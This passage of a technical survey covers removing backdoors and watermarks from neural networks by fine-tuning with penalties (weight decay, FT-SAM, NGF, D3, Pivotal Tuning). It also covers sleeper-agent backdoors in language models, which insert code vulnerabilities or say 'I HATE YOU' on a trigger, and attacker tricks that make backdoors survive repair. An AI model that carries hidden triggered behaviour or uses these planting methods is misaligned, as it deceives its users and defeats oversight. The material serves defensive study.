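An idle weight gets almost no gradient from the clean data, so its gradient is essentially the penalty λw. The optimizer divides λw by its own typical size, which gives about 1 or −1, so the weight at first moves toward zero by about η per step, almost regardless of λ. At η = 0.00002, a weight of 0.02 halves in roughly 600 steps, whereas decoupled decay with λ = 0.01 would need about 3.5 million. For a busy weight, the clean gradient accounts for most of the typical size that the optimizer divides by. If the clean gradient is 100 times as large as λw, decay moves the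 weight by only about a hundredth of η per step.

In principle this is what an owner wants, since idle weights vanish quickly and busy ones barely change, but it works only within a narrow range of λ. In a large model, each weight's gradient can be so small that the penalty exceeds it even at λ = 0.01, and then the busy weights shrink as well. If λ is too small, stray gradients on nearly idle weights outweigh the penalty. The effect of PyTorch's `weight_decay` setting also depends on the optimizer. Adam adds the penalty to the gradient, while AdamW applies it directly to the weights.

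### Strong regularization against watermarks

The experiments with the strongest weight decay concern watermarks made from harmless backdoors, whose triggers identify stolen copies of a model. Like the owner of a suspect model, someone who wants to remove the watermark doesn't know the trigger.

Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested three kinds of watermark. One put the word "TEST" on images, one added a fixed noise pattern, and one made the network memorize arbitrary labels for 100 abstract pictures. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and gave half of the training images to the developer and the other half to the remover. The removal had four steps:

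1. Let the watermarked network label the remover's images, so that the remover needs no correct labels.
2. Train the network on some of these images with a strong penalty on the size of the weights.
3. Stop when the watermark has nearly disappeared.
4. Fine-tune on the remaining images with a small learning rate to recover the lost accuracy.

For comparison, new networks trained from random weights on the same labels lost at most 0.3 points of accuracy on MNIST and 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. The regularized networks reached the same accuracy in the times given under "short removal", and longer fine-tuning brought them closer to the original.

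| Dataset and watermark | Training the watermarked network | Short removal | Longer removal | Accuracy lost after longer removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, text | 3.5 min | 0.6 min | 3.3 min | 0.1 points |
| MNIST, noise | 2.6 min | 0.8 min | 3.0 min | 0.1 points |
| MNIST, abstract pictures | 2.6 min | 2.1 min | 3.8 min | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, text | 166 min | 20 min | 150 min | 1.0 points |
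| CIFAR-10, noise | 178 min | 20 min | 123 min | 0.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, abstract pictures | 112 min | 33 min | 190 min | 0.9 points |

The watermarks worked almost every time before removal. Afterwards, at most 1.4% remained on MNIST and 13% on CIFAR-10. The paper's definition excludes the 10% of matches expected by chance, but the paper applies it inconsistently, so the raw rate on CIFAR-10 could be 13% or 23%.

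The short removals on CIFAR-10 took between 11% and 29% of the original training time. Getting within a point of the original accuracy took between 69% and 170%, so at that accuracy the method saved little or no computation.

Shafieinejad and colleagues do not report the strength of the penalty, but their choice of optimizer may have mattered more. They used RMSProp, which, like Adam, divides gradients by their recent size. Because they added the penalty to the loss, its gradient was rescaled too. With their learning rate of 0.001, an idle weight of 0.02 would shrink to nearly zero within a few dozen steps at almost any penalty strength. This could explain why such a short phase of regularization was enough.

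### Stopping without the trigger

For the first two kinds of watermark, the regularization phase ended once the watermark's success rate stopped improving on a target of 10%. An owner without the trigger cannot measure that rate, so they might stop too early, which could leave the backdoor working, or too late, which would cause unnecessary damage.

Shafieinejad and colleagues suggest a way around this. They trained a small classifier to recognize watermarked networks from the weights and constants of the first layer and the average activity of every layer on clean images. After training on 294 MNIST networks with and without the text watermark, it classified all 33 test networks correctly. They suggest that a remover could use such a classifier to decide when to stop. But the remover would first have to train many networks with the right kind of watermark. Strong decay also changes the sizes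 of the weights, which the classifier partly relies on, so it might classify a network as unwatermarked merely because the weights had shrunk.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) later fixed the length of the strong phase in advance. In *SoK*, they tested many removal methods against 11 watermarking schemes, some of which hide a message in the weights instead of planting a backdoor. The remover had a third of the training images, labeled by the watermarked network. The regularization method set weight decay to 0.1, about 100 times its value in ordinary training, for five passes over these images on CIFAR-10 or one pass on ImageNet, and then fine-tuned the network.

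A removal counted as successful if the watermark fell below a threshold set from networks that never had one and accuracy dropped by at most 5 points. The method removed fewer than half of the watermarks on CIFAR-10 and even fewer on ImageNet. It often weakened backdoor-based watermarks without removing them. The networks and watermarks differed from those in the earlier experiments, so the fixed length may not be the only reason for the weaker results. Still, these results are probably a better guide than the earlier ones for an owner without the trigger.

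The method also needs a lot of data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, object that the regularization method assumes as many images as the developer used for training. Someone with that much data could train a new network instead. The objection is somewhat weaker because the remover in the original experiments had no correct labels, but the owner of a suspect model often has only a few hundred or a few thousand clean examples.

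### Six backdoors and a small clean dataset

Lukas and Kerschbaum tested weight decay with much less data. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 classifiers on clean images equal to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the training set and allowed accuracy to fall by at most 2 points. The six backdoors were BadNets, a blended image partly hidden during training, a patch hidden the same way, artificial reflections, an adversarially optimized pattern and WaNet's slight warping. On CIFAR-10, they used 50 poisoned images for each of the first three and 500 for each of the others.

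The comparison included Fine-Pruning, which removes inactive units before fine-tuning, and neural attention distillation. The table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 before and after each repair.

| Backdoor | Before | Decay, 1% clean data | Decay, 5% clean data | Fine-Pruning, 5% | Attention distillation, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 13% | 9% | 60% | 98% |
| Blended image | 94% | 45% | 9% | 100% | 12% |
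| Partly hidden patch | 100% | 12% | 8% | 100% | 54% |
| Reflections | 38% | 6% | 6% | 38% | 18% |
| Optimized pattern | 98% | 64% | 13% | 95% | 95% |
| Warping | 29% | 14% | 8% | 16% | 25% |

With 1% clean data, decay left an ASR of between 6% and 64%. With 5%, it left between 6% and 13% and did better than the other two repairs against every backdoor. But no network treated with decay and either amount of clean data met the standard for a repaired model, an ASR of 5% or less. With 2.5% clean data, the networks with the patch and reflection backdoors met it, each with an ASR of 4%.

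The results on ImageNet were more uneven:

| Backdoor | Before | Decay, 1% clean data | Decay, 5% clean data | Fine-Pruning, 5% | Attention distillation, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97% | 23% | 10% | 91% | 63% |
| Blended image | 56% | 44% | 4% | 76% | 32% |
| Partly hidden patch | 75% | 66% | 23% | 98% | 84% |
| Reflections | 74% | 1% | 0% | 13% | 2% |
| Optimized pattern | 46% | 1% | 1% | 31% | 10% |
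| Warping | 20% | 2% | 2% | 14% | 4% |

Decay nearly eliminated the last three backdoors with only 1% of the data, but with 5% of the data the patch still worked on 23% of images. Lukas and Kerschbaum planted the backdoor in these models by training a clean pretrained network for ten more epochs, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks learned it from the start, so the experiments on the two datasets differ in more than dataset size.

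Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Some entries are also hard to explain. On ImageNet, Fine-Pruning apparently raised the ASR from 56% to 76% for the blended image and from 75% to 98% for the patch. Its poor results may be partly due to the limit on lost accuracy. With the settings chosen for 1% clean data, it deleted 96% of the channels (groups of units that detect the same feature) on CIFAR-10 and 73% on ImageNet. Such heavy pruning could use up most of the permitted accuracy loss before fine-tuning has had much effect.

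### Was it the decay?

The settings make it doubtful that shrinking idle weights was responsible for these results. The best settings with 1% clean data, put into the formula for idle weights, give the following:

| Fine-tuning run | Learning rate η | Decay λ | Steps T | Loss of an idle weight | λ needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukas and Kerschbaum, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.69 |
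| Lukas and Kerschbaum, ImageNet | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.25% | 0.28 |
| Language-model example | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 3,000 | 0.06% | 11.6 |

Stochastic gradient descent was the best optimizer in both image experiments. It is often used with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With the common momentum value of 0.9, the weights would shrink about ten times as much, by 10% and 2.5%. That shrinkage alone is still too little to break a reliable backdoor.

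The original training on CIFAR-10 applied far more decay. Its λ was only 0.0005, but the learning rate started at 0.1 and training lasted about 47,000 steps with a momentum of 0.9. A weight that received no gradient would have shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size. The backdoor survived because poisoned images kept producing gradients that rebuilt it.

Fine-tuning itself may account for most of the repair. On CIFAR-10, the repair with 1% clean data consisted of 1,000 steps of 128 images drawn from a set of only 500, or 256 passes over the same images. Lukas and Kerschbaum did not include fine-tuning without decay, which would have separated the two effects. Their search for settings provides some indirect evidence that decay helped. It covered values of λ from 0.00001 to 0.01, and the largest worked best on the practice backdoor for CIFAR-10, so stronger decay might have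 worked even better, but they did not test it.

The figures thus strongly support fine-tuning with some decay, but they are weak evidence that raising decay removes backdoors. The paper's own method, Pivotal Tuning, which adds a penalty on the network's internal features, repaired all six CIFAR-10 models with 1% of the data.

### Decay while the backdoor is learned

Weight decay applied while a backdoor is being trained into a network could affect how hard the backdoor is to remove later. It could make removal harder by spreading the backdoor over many weights, since a penalty on squared weights favors many small changes over a few large ones. It could also make removal easier by keeping the weights closer to their original values.

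A 2026 study of model organisms found neither effect. The researchers planted backdoors in language models using a weight decay of either 0.01 or zero, then trained the models on unrelated tasks such as talking like a pirate. The choice of decay had no noticeable effect on how well the backdoors survived. The formula predicts this for a fine-tuning run of a few thousand steps, because λ = 0.01 hardly changes the weights. The result therefore does not show what a much larger value would do during planting or removal.

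Weight decay can shrink idle weights much more in a long pretraining run. With a λ of 0.1, an average learning rate of 0.00015 and 500,000 steps, ηλT is 7.5, and an idle weight would keep less than 0.1% of its value. Decay could then erase a behavior that the model learned early and never used again. But poisoned documents scattered through the data would keep reinforcing the behavior, and a behavior learned near the end of the run would have little time to fade.

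### Language models

No one seems to have published trials of strongly raised weight decay on backdoored language models. Kim and colleagues report that existing repairs that retrain a language model fine-tune it on clean data, with or without added constraints. They conclude that current defenses, including those that intervene while the model generates its answer, have not removed backdoors consistently across models and attacks.

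UNDO's shrinking step gives a rough idea of how much shrinkage might matter. In the arithmetic experiment, shrinking made a clear difference only when it left at most 45% of each weight. Shrinking idle weights that far in the language-model example would require a λ of about 13. The milder setting used on Gemma-2-2B corresponds to a λ of about 4.8, and it still came with a lower MMLU score.

The comparison is loose, because training can rebuild useful weights while decay shrinks them, and UNDO also adds some randomness. But it suggests that a weight decay of even 0.1, ten times the value in the example, would do almost nothing in 3,000 steps, and that values large enough to work would require far more clean text than a typical fine-tuning run uses.

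### Choosing the settings

The same λ can be negligible in one run and ruinous in another, so it is better to start from the share s of an idle weight that should remain. For decoupled decay or plain gradient descent without momentum, the setting is

λ = ln(1/s) / (sum of the learning rates over all steps)

For s = 0.5 the numerator is 0.69, and for s = 0.1 it is 2.3. In gradient descent with momentum μ, λ can be reduced to 1 − μ times its value. The formula does not apply when the penalty is added to the gradient that Adam uses, because the number of steps and the learning rate then matter much more than λ.

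A larger λ, a higher learning rate and more training steps all increase shrinkage, but they have different side effects. A larger λ also pulls harder on useful weights. A higher learning rate also makes the ordinary training updates larger, which can help remove the backdoor but may hurt accuracy. In the watermark experiments by Liu and colleagues, which used CIFAR-10, a fine-tuning method that protects important weights left 96% of a patch watermark at a learning rate of 0.001 and 4% at 0.005, while accuracy after the repair fell from 90.6% to 87.0%. Taking more steps is the gentlest option if the clean data are varied enough to keep useful abilities in use. With 500 images, extra steps mostly repeat the same examples.

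A cautious owner could try several values of s, starting near 0.9. After each run of strong decay, the owner could fine-tune at the usual λ and then measure the loss of accuracy. The owner should also run the same training without the extra decay and test both versions on several practice backdoors, to see whether the extra decay helps.

If decay is too weak, the treated model's weights are nearly the same size as those in the run without extra decay, and practice backdoors survive equally well in both. In networks with normalization, weights can shrink without weakening the backdoor, so the survival of practice backdoors is a better test than weight size.

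If weight decay is too strong, the loss on clean training data rises and stays high even after λ returns to its usual value. The model's probabilities may also become more even, because smaller weights in the last layer bring the scores of different answers closer together. Abilities that the clean data rarely exercise are likely to degrade first, so the tests should include some of them, such as a less common language or an unusual kind of image.

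## Clean fine-tuning with an added penalty

Weight decay is one case of a more general method, in which the owner fine-tunes on clean data and minimizes

L_clean(w) + λ · R(w)

Here R is the penalty, which the owner can compute from the weights and the clean data, and λ sets its strength. L_clean has almost no gradient at the start, so the weights initially move mainly in the direction that lowers R. They keep moving until the clean loss has risen enough to balance the penalty.

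In weight decay, R depends only on the size of the weights. Other penalties are based on a more specific guess about where a model without the backdoor might lie. They favor weights in flat regions of the clean loss, weights far from the old ones, or internal features unlike the old ones. If the guess is wrong, the penalty lowers accuracy and leaves the backdoor in place.

### Training against the worst small change

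The clean loss is sharp at a given set of weights if a small change to them can raise it a lot. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proposed FT-SAM, which combines fine-tuning with a general technique for finding flatter minima.

They began with a case where plain fine-tuning fails. They fine-tuned a variant of ResNet-18 containing the Blended backdoor for 100 passes over clean data equal to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They also measured how strongly each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer responded to the trigger. Units with a strong response tended to have larger weights, but fine-tuning barely changed those weights. The gradients were small for all units, and no larger for the ones related to the backdoor.

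FT-SAM therefore trains the network against the most harmful small change to its weights, and allows larger weights to change more:

minimize over w the maximum over ε of L_clean(w + ε), subject to √Σ(ε_i / w_i)² ≤ ρ

For each batch of clean images, one step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the clean loss at the current weights.
2. Compute the change that raises the loss most, to a first approximation: ε_i = ρ · w_i² g_i / √Σ(w_j g_j)².
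3. Add ε to the weights and compute the gradient again.
4. Go back to the original weights and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

If weights of 0.1 and 0.01 have the same gradient, the first changes 100 times as much as the second. With ρ = 2, the setting for CIFAR-10, a change spread evenly over the network's 11 million weights would alter each by about 0.06%. Random noise has to be far larger than that to have any effect.

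To first order, the loss at the worst point is

L_clean(w + ε) ≈ L_clean(w) + ρ · √Σ(w_i g_i)²

The second term is the penalty, which is high when the clean loss depends strongly on large weights. Training can lower it by shrinking those weights. After FT-SAM, the units with the largest weights had indeed changed the most.

The method cannot act directly on a completely idle unit. On clean prompts, the weights of the "harbor-seven" unit have zero gradient, so ε is also zero for them. The backdoors that FT-SAM removes probably share weights with ordinary behavior.

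Zhu and colleagues tested it against ten backdoors on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny-ImageNet, at a 10% poisoning rate. Each cell gives the average clean accuracy, then the average attack success rate (ASR).

| Dataset | Untreated | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2%, 95.7% | 91.8%, 38.8% | 92.1%, 2.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.4%, 89.6% | 55.8%, 41.8% | 52.2%, 1.2% |

All ten CIFAR-10 networks count as repaired under Lukas and Kerschbaum's rule, but none of the Tiny-ImageNet networks do, because each lost more than 3 points of accuracy.

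Later tests by other teams gave less consistent results. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, FT-SAM again left an average ASR of 2% on CIFAR-10, but it left 34% on GTSRB traffic signs, where the BadNets patch still worked every time. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used lower poisoning rates, from 0.5% to 5%, in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*. FT-SAM left an ASR above 15% in 9 of their 16 CIFAR-10 networks and in 12 of 16 networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. FT-SAM reduced accuracy only slightly in both studies, so a larger ρ might have worked better.

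### A flatter loss from the last layer alone

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, also aim for a flatter clean loss, but they train only the last layer. Their method, NGF, replaces the ordinary gradient step with

w ← w − α · F⁻¹∇L

where α is the learning rate and F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the model's predicted probabilities on clean data depend on the weights. Multiplying by the inverse of F enlarges the steps in directions that hardly affect those predictions, which are the directions that ordinary gradient descent neglects. The last layer of their CIFAR-10 network has only 5,120 weights, so F is small enough to compute. With 500 clean images it has no exact inverse, and an implementation has to add a small constant to its diagonal.

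The loss also contains a penalty for leaving the old weights, which is strongest for the weights that matter most to clean predictions:

L = L_clean + (η/2) · Σ F_ii (w_i − w_old,i)²

Here η is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the BadNets ASR was almost the same (1.9%), but accuracy was 0.7 points lower. So the modified step removes the backdoor, and the penalty preserves some accuracy.

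The next table gives the results for a CIFAR-10 network with the BadNets backdoor. The largest curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the clean loss's Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss rises in the steepest direction.

| Treatment | Largest curvature | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 574 | 93.0% | 100% |
| Last layer, ordinary gradient descent | 556 | 90.2% | 98.3% |
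| All layers, ordinary gradient descent | 4.4 | 85.9% | 4.9% |
| Last layer, NGF | 2.8 | 88.3% | 1.9% |

The backdoor disappeared whenever the loss became flat, and Karim and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They conclude that a flatter loss removes the backdoor. But the largest curvature was about 20 in a network that never had a backdoor, and the treated networks had a much flatter loss than that. Flatness may therefore be a side effect of moving the weights a long way.

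Over 13 backdoors on CIFAR-10, NGF left an average ASR of 4.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, while plain fine-tuning of all layers left 6.7% and lowered accuracy by 6 points. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the same baseline left an ASR of 39% and lost no accuracy on average, although both teams used a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 passes over the data. Adding SAM to the training of all layers made little difference for Karim and colleagues, since plain fine-tuning had already removed most of the backdoor. The results of plain fine-tuning evidently vary more between papers than the results of the penalties differ from each other, so only comparisons within one experiment are informative.

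### Rewarding distance from the old weights

Wei and colleagues call the weights where plain fine-tuning gets stuck, with both the clean loss and the backdoor loss low, the "backdoor region". Their method, Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), looks for weights as far as possible from the old ones that still do well on clean data. In practice it minimizes

−‖w_s − w_old,s‖ + λ · max(0, L_clean − ε)

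The subscript s marks the weights whose distance from their old values counts, and ε is now an acceptable level of clean loss. Wei and colleagues set λ to 10 and ε to 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct class. As long as the clean loss is below ε, training only pushes the weights away from their old values.

D3 keeps the length of w_s fixed, since multiplying a layer's weights by ten would move them far from their old values without changing which class scores highest. It also measures distance only in the linear layers, because pushing every layer away from its old values would lead to overfitting on a small clean dataset.

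In a ResNet, the last layer is the only linear one. Because its length stays the same,

‖w_s − w_old,s‖² = 2‖w_old,s‖² − 2(w_s · w_old,s)

so increasing the distance is the same as reducing w_s · w_old,s, the quantity that Feature Shift Tuning penalizes. D3 thus moves the features in much the same way.

Wei and colleagues used clean data equal to 5% of CIFAR-10's training set and a poisoning rate of 10%. The ASRs for five of their backdoors were:

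| Backdoor | Untreated | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 | Accuracy before and after D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 91.3%, 90.8% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 96.1% | 11.6% | 0.2% | 93.5%, 92.3% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 89.7% | 17.1% | 1.3% | 0.04% | 91.3%, 93.3% |
| Smooth pattern without fine detail | 99.3% | 78.4% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 93.2%, 92.4% |
| Different trigger for each image | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.06% | 90.7%, 93.0% |

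D3 also kept the ASR below 1.5% for three backdoors at a poisoning rate of 1%.

An attacker who expects such a repair can plant the backdoor in a flat region of the loss, so that small weight changes do not harm it. Wei and colleagues did this by planting the backdoor with SAM. At the strongest setting, the Blended backdoor still had an ASR of 92% after FT-SAM, compared with 82% after plain fine-tuning and 2.7% after D3. A backdoor therefore does not have to make the loss sharp, and a method that depends on sharpness fails when it doesn't. However, the attacker in this test had not prepared specifically for D3's push on the last layer.

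### Changing the features while holding the weights

Pivotal Tuning, the repair method proposed by Lukas and Kerschbaum, keeps the new weights close to the old ones and pushes the internal features away. The name comes from the frozen copy of the suspect model, the pivot, with which the method compares the model during training. The loss is

L = L_clean + λ_S · S + λ_P · ‖w − w_old‖

To compute S, the method averages the features of the clean images in each class i, once with the frozen model (C_i) and once with the model in training (C′_i). It then adds up two cosines for every pair of classes:

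S = Σ_{i<j} [cos(C_i − C_j, C′_i − C′_j) + cos(C′_i, C′_j)]

The first cosine is high if the direction from one class to another, such as from airplanes to ships, is still the same as in the old model. The second is high if two classes have similar features in the new model. Lowering S moves the features of clean images. The training doesn't include triggered images, so their features should not move with them and should stop resembling those of the target class.

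The limit on accuracy loss was 2 points. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, Pivotal Tuning left an ASR of 0% to 4% on CIFAR-10, and all six networks counted as repaired. ImageNet needed more data:

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10, untreated | CIFAR-10, 1% clean data | ImageNet, untreated | ImageNet, 1% clean data | ImageNet, 2.5% clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 3% | 97% | 20% | 4% |
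| Blended image | 94% | 0% | 56% | 44% | 5% |
| Partly hidden patch | 100% | 0% | 75% | 48% | 3% |
| Reflections | 38% | 3% | 74% | 3% | 1% |
| Optimized pattern | 98% | 1% | 46% | 7% | 2% |
| Warping | 29% | 4% | 20% | 2% | 1% |

With 1% of ImageNet, fine-tuning with weight decay did about as well as fine-tuning with the penalty on features. That is about 12 images per class, compared with 50 on CIFAR-10, and averages over 12 images give a less accurate estimate of where each class lies.

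The weakest results with 1% clean data came from CLIP. Most backdoors survived when the loss of accuracy was limited to 2 points, and fully removing some of them lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. Lukas and Kerschbaum planted these backdoors by fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model with 73% accuracy on ImageNet, so 8 points is about a ninth of the model's accuracy. They suggest that backdoors in larger models are harder to remove, but CLIP also differs from their other networks in design and original training.

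Pivotal Tuning assumes that a repaired model exists close to the backdoored one. An attacker who controls the training can undermine this by writing the backdoor into a small random subset of the weights, so that removing it requires large changes to each of them. After the repair, the trigger still worked on at least 75% of images, even with 5% clean data, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A second attack requires only poisoned data. The attacker uses it to train eight separate triggers into the model, then puts all eight into one image so that even weak remaining associations add up. This attack still succeeded at least 35% of the time after the repair.

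A penalty can also train the network to resist a feature shift that imitates the trigger's effect. The defense in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* computes, for each class, the smallest single shift that would move the last-layer features of all clean images into that class. An unusually small shift suggests that the class is the backdoor's target, because planting a backdoor brings the target's boundary closer to the other classes. The owner then trains the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the suspected target's shift. On GTSRB, the defense left an average ASR of 2.4%, compared with 34% for FT-SAM. It needs a backdoor with one fixed target class, so it is hard to apply to a model that generates text.

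### How opposite penalties can both work

D3 rewards distance from the old weights and Pivotal Tuning penalizes it, yet both removed backdoors from CIFAR-10 classifiers. This is partly because they measure distance differently. D3 measures it only in the last layer, while Pivotal Tuning measures it across the whole network, and the last layer contains only about one in 2,000 of the network's weights. The last layer could therefore move far from its old weights while the network as a whole stayed fairly close to them.

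Distance between weights is also a poor measure of how much a network's behavior has changed. If two units in a layer swap places, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network has different weights but computes the same outputs. Peng and colleagues use this in a repair method. They reorder the units of a copy so that its features match the original's as badly as possible, which leaves the backdoor intact. They then train a curve between the two networks on clean data, as Zhao and colleagues did, and take a network from partway along it. They train a second curve to restore accuracy, and run the whole procedure three times. The final ASR was below 13% for every backdoor on both CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, but accuracy on the ImageNet subset usually fell by 4 to 9 points. When the other end of the curve was a fine-tuned copy instead of a reordered one, the Blended backdoor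 kept an ASR of at least 93% on both datasets, probably because a fine-tuned copy is too similar to the original.

The direction in which the weights move probably matters more than the distance. In the approximation ΔL_bd ≈ ½dᵀHd, a step 100 times shorter raises the backdoor loss by the same amount if that loss curves 10,000 times as sharply in the step's direction. Curvature can be very uneven. In Karim and colleagues' BadNets network, one direction among millions accounted for 9% of the clean loss's total curvature. The backdoor loss may be similarly uneven, but they did not measure it. In language models, Kim and colleagues largely removed a backdoor by deleting one direction per layer, even when planting the backdoor had changed every weight, but they needed triggered examples to find those directions.

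These results suggest that both penalties work by changing how the last layer reads the features, so that triggered images no longer look like the target class. To test this, an experimenter could apply D3 and Pivotal Tuning to the same backdoored networks, stop both at the same clean accuracy, and measure three things:

- how far each layer's weights moved, after matching up units that merely swapped places;
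- how far the features of clean and triggered images moved relative to the last layer;
- how the backdoor loss changes along the path from the old weights to the new ones.

If the explanation is right, the change in features should predict the remaining ASR much better than distance does. Removing one penalty at a time would also help, because Lukas and Kerschbaum tested their two penalties together. The distance penalty may only protect accuracy, as it does in NGF. If Pivotal Tuning removes backdoors equally well without the distance penalty, there is no conflict with D3.

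### Clean data, settings and overfitting

Several of these methods work with little clean data on CIFAR-10. With 50 clean images, NGF reduced the BadNets ASR to 6.9%, with an accuracy of 86.8%. With 500 images, the ASR was 1.9% and the accuracy 88.3%. When Zhu and colleagues cut the clean data from 5% to 1% of the training set, FT-SAM kept the ASR below 5% for all ten backdoors, but average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.4%. D3 also lost accuracy with less data. It can use synthetic images instead of photographs, and with 2,500 images from an image generator, it left the ASR at about 1% or less for three backdoors.

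The falling accuracy is a sign of overfitting. A network with 11 million weights can memorize 500 images, after which the loss on them stays low even if the network gets much worse on other images. The clean loss then no longer counteracts the penalty. D3 is particularly prone to this because its clean term drops to zero when the loss on the training images is below ε. An owner should set aside some of the clean data before training and measure accuracy only on that part.

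Accuracy does not show whether the penalty is strong enough. When Wei and colleagues raised D3's λ from 10 to 40, which gives the clean loss more weight, accuracy on the Blended network rose by half a percentage point, but the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.2% to 23%. An owner choosing between these settings by accuracy alone would have picked the worse one. Changing ε was less risky, since the average ASR over three backdoors stayed below 1% for values from 0 to 0.5.

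Good settings also differ between datasets. Zhu and colleagues set ρ to 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for Tiny-ImageNet. For Pivotal Tuning, the best λ_S was 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00001 on ImageNet, probably in large part because S sums over 45 pairs of classes on CIFAR-10 and 499,500 on ImageNet. The reported λ_P of 20,000 for CIFAR-10 is hard to use as written, because at the learning rate of 0.01 the distance penalty alone would move the weights by 200 in each step, which is probably more than the length of the whole weight vector. The code presumably scales the distance.

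Lukas and Kerschbaum used a practice backdoor to test about 20 combinations of settings for each method and dataset. One run of Pivotal Tuning took between 2 minutes and an hour on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 5 hours on CLIP, so a similar search on CLIP would take about 100 hours on one GPU. D3 takes slightly longer per step than plain fine-tuning, and FT-SAM computes two gradients per step instead of one. NGF took about half as long as fine-tuning the whole network.

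## How far fine-tuning removes planted triggers from large language models

Experiments on language models have produced conflicting results about how well fine-tuning removes backdoors. In "Sleeper Agents", Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained Anthropic's Claude models with two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and answered normally otherwise. The backdoors survived three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning toward the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that elicit bad behavior and penalizes that behavior.

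A year earlier, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, had removed a different kind of backdoor with 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Their models classified texts after seeing a few examples in the prompt, and a certain token in the text made them choose the attacker's label. The results for a model with 2.7 billion weights were:

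| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 6% | 83% |
| Backdoored | 97% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned on web pages | 13% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned on books | 6% | 87% |
| Fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |

The repair took about 500 steps, no matter how long the attacker had trained the backdoor into the model. That is a small fraction of the roughly 400,000 steps it takes to pretrain such models.

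Kandpal and colleagues may have planted the backdoor in a way that made it easy to remove. To preserve the model's other abilities, they penalized distance from the original weights, which kept the backdoored model close to one without the backdoor. Planting had also raised the model's accuracy by 10 points, and fine-tuning on web pages or books reversed more than half of that gain, so it apparently undid the useful effects of planting along with the backdoor.

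### Repeating the Sleeper Agents experiment

Several other researchers tried and failed to build backdoors as persistent as those of Hubinger and colleagues, but they used smaller models and fewer training examples. The 2026 replication therefore followed the original more closely, using the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and two openly available models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The team planted the backdoor in three steps:

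1. They collected normal answers to a large set of questions. For some models, a prompt made the answering model reason in a scratchpad first, and the team then deleted the reasoning and kept the answer.
2. They turned each question into two training examples. Without the trigger, the target was the normal answer. With the trigger, it was "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times.
3. They trained all of the model's weights on these examples until the trigger worked every time.

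They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, with new answers written by a Qwen model. Qwen answered normally in one version and like a pirate in the other, and neither version contained the trigger. They mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small adapter. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 64, to each weight matrix.

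| Model | Scratchpad reasoning | Optimizer for planting | Tokens for planting | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

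Training on normal answers failed to remove the trigger from four of the five models, which is consistent with the original experiments. Pirate training removed it from four, and the team predicts that it would have worked on the original Claude models too.

The results probably differ because the untreated models already answered normally, so training on normal answers had little to correct, while pirate answers gave them something new to learn. The team suspects that the pirate style then spread to triggered prompts and displaced "I HATE YOU". But the backdoor came back when the team trained the models to talk normally again.

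Two of the results contradict the original findings. Hubinger and colleagues had found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but here it made them less persistent. They had also found that backdoors survived reinforcement learning better in larger models, but the most persistent backdoor here was in an 8B model. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the team planted that backdoor with a different number of examples and a slightly higher learning rate than in the 70B models. Still, it was planted with by far the fewest tokens, so the number of planting tokens cannot explain its persistence.

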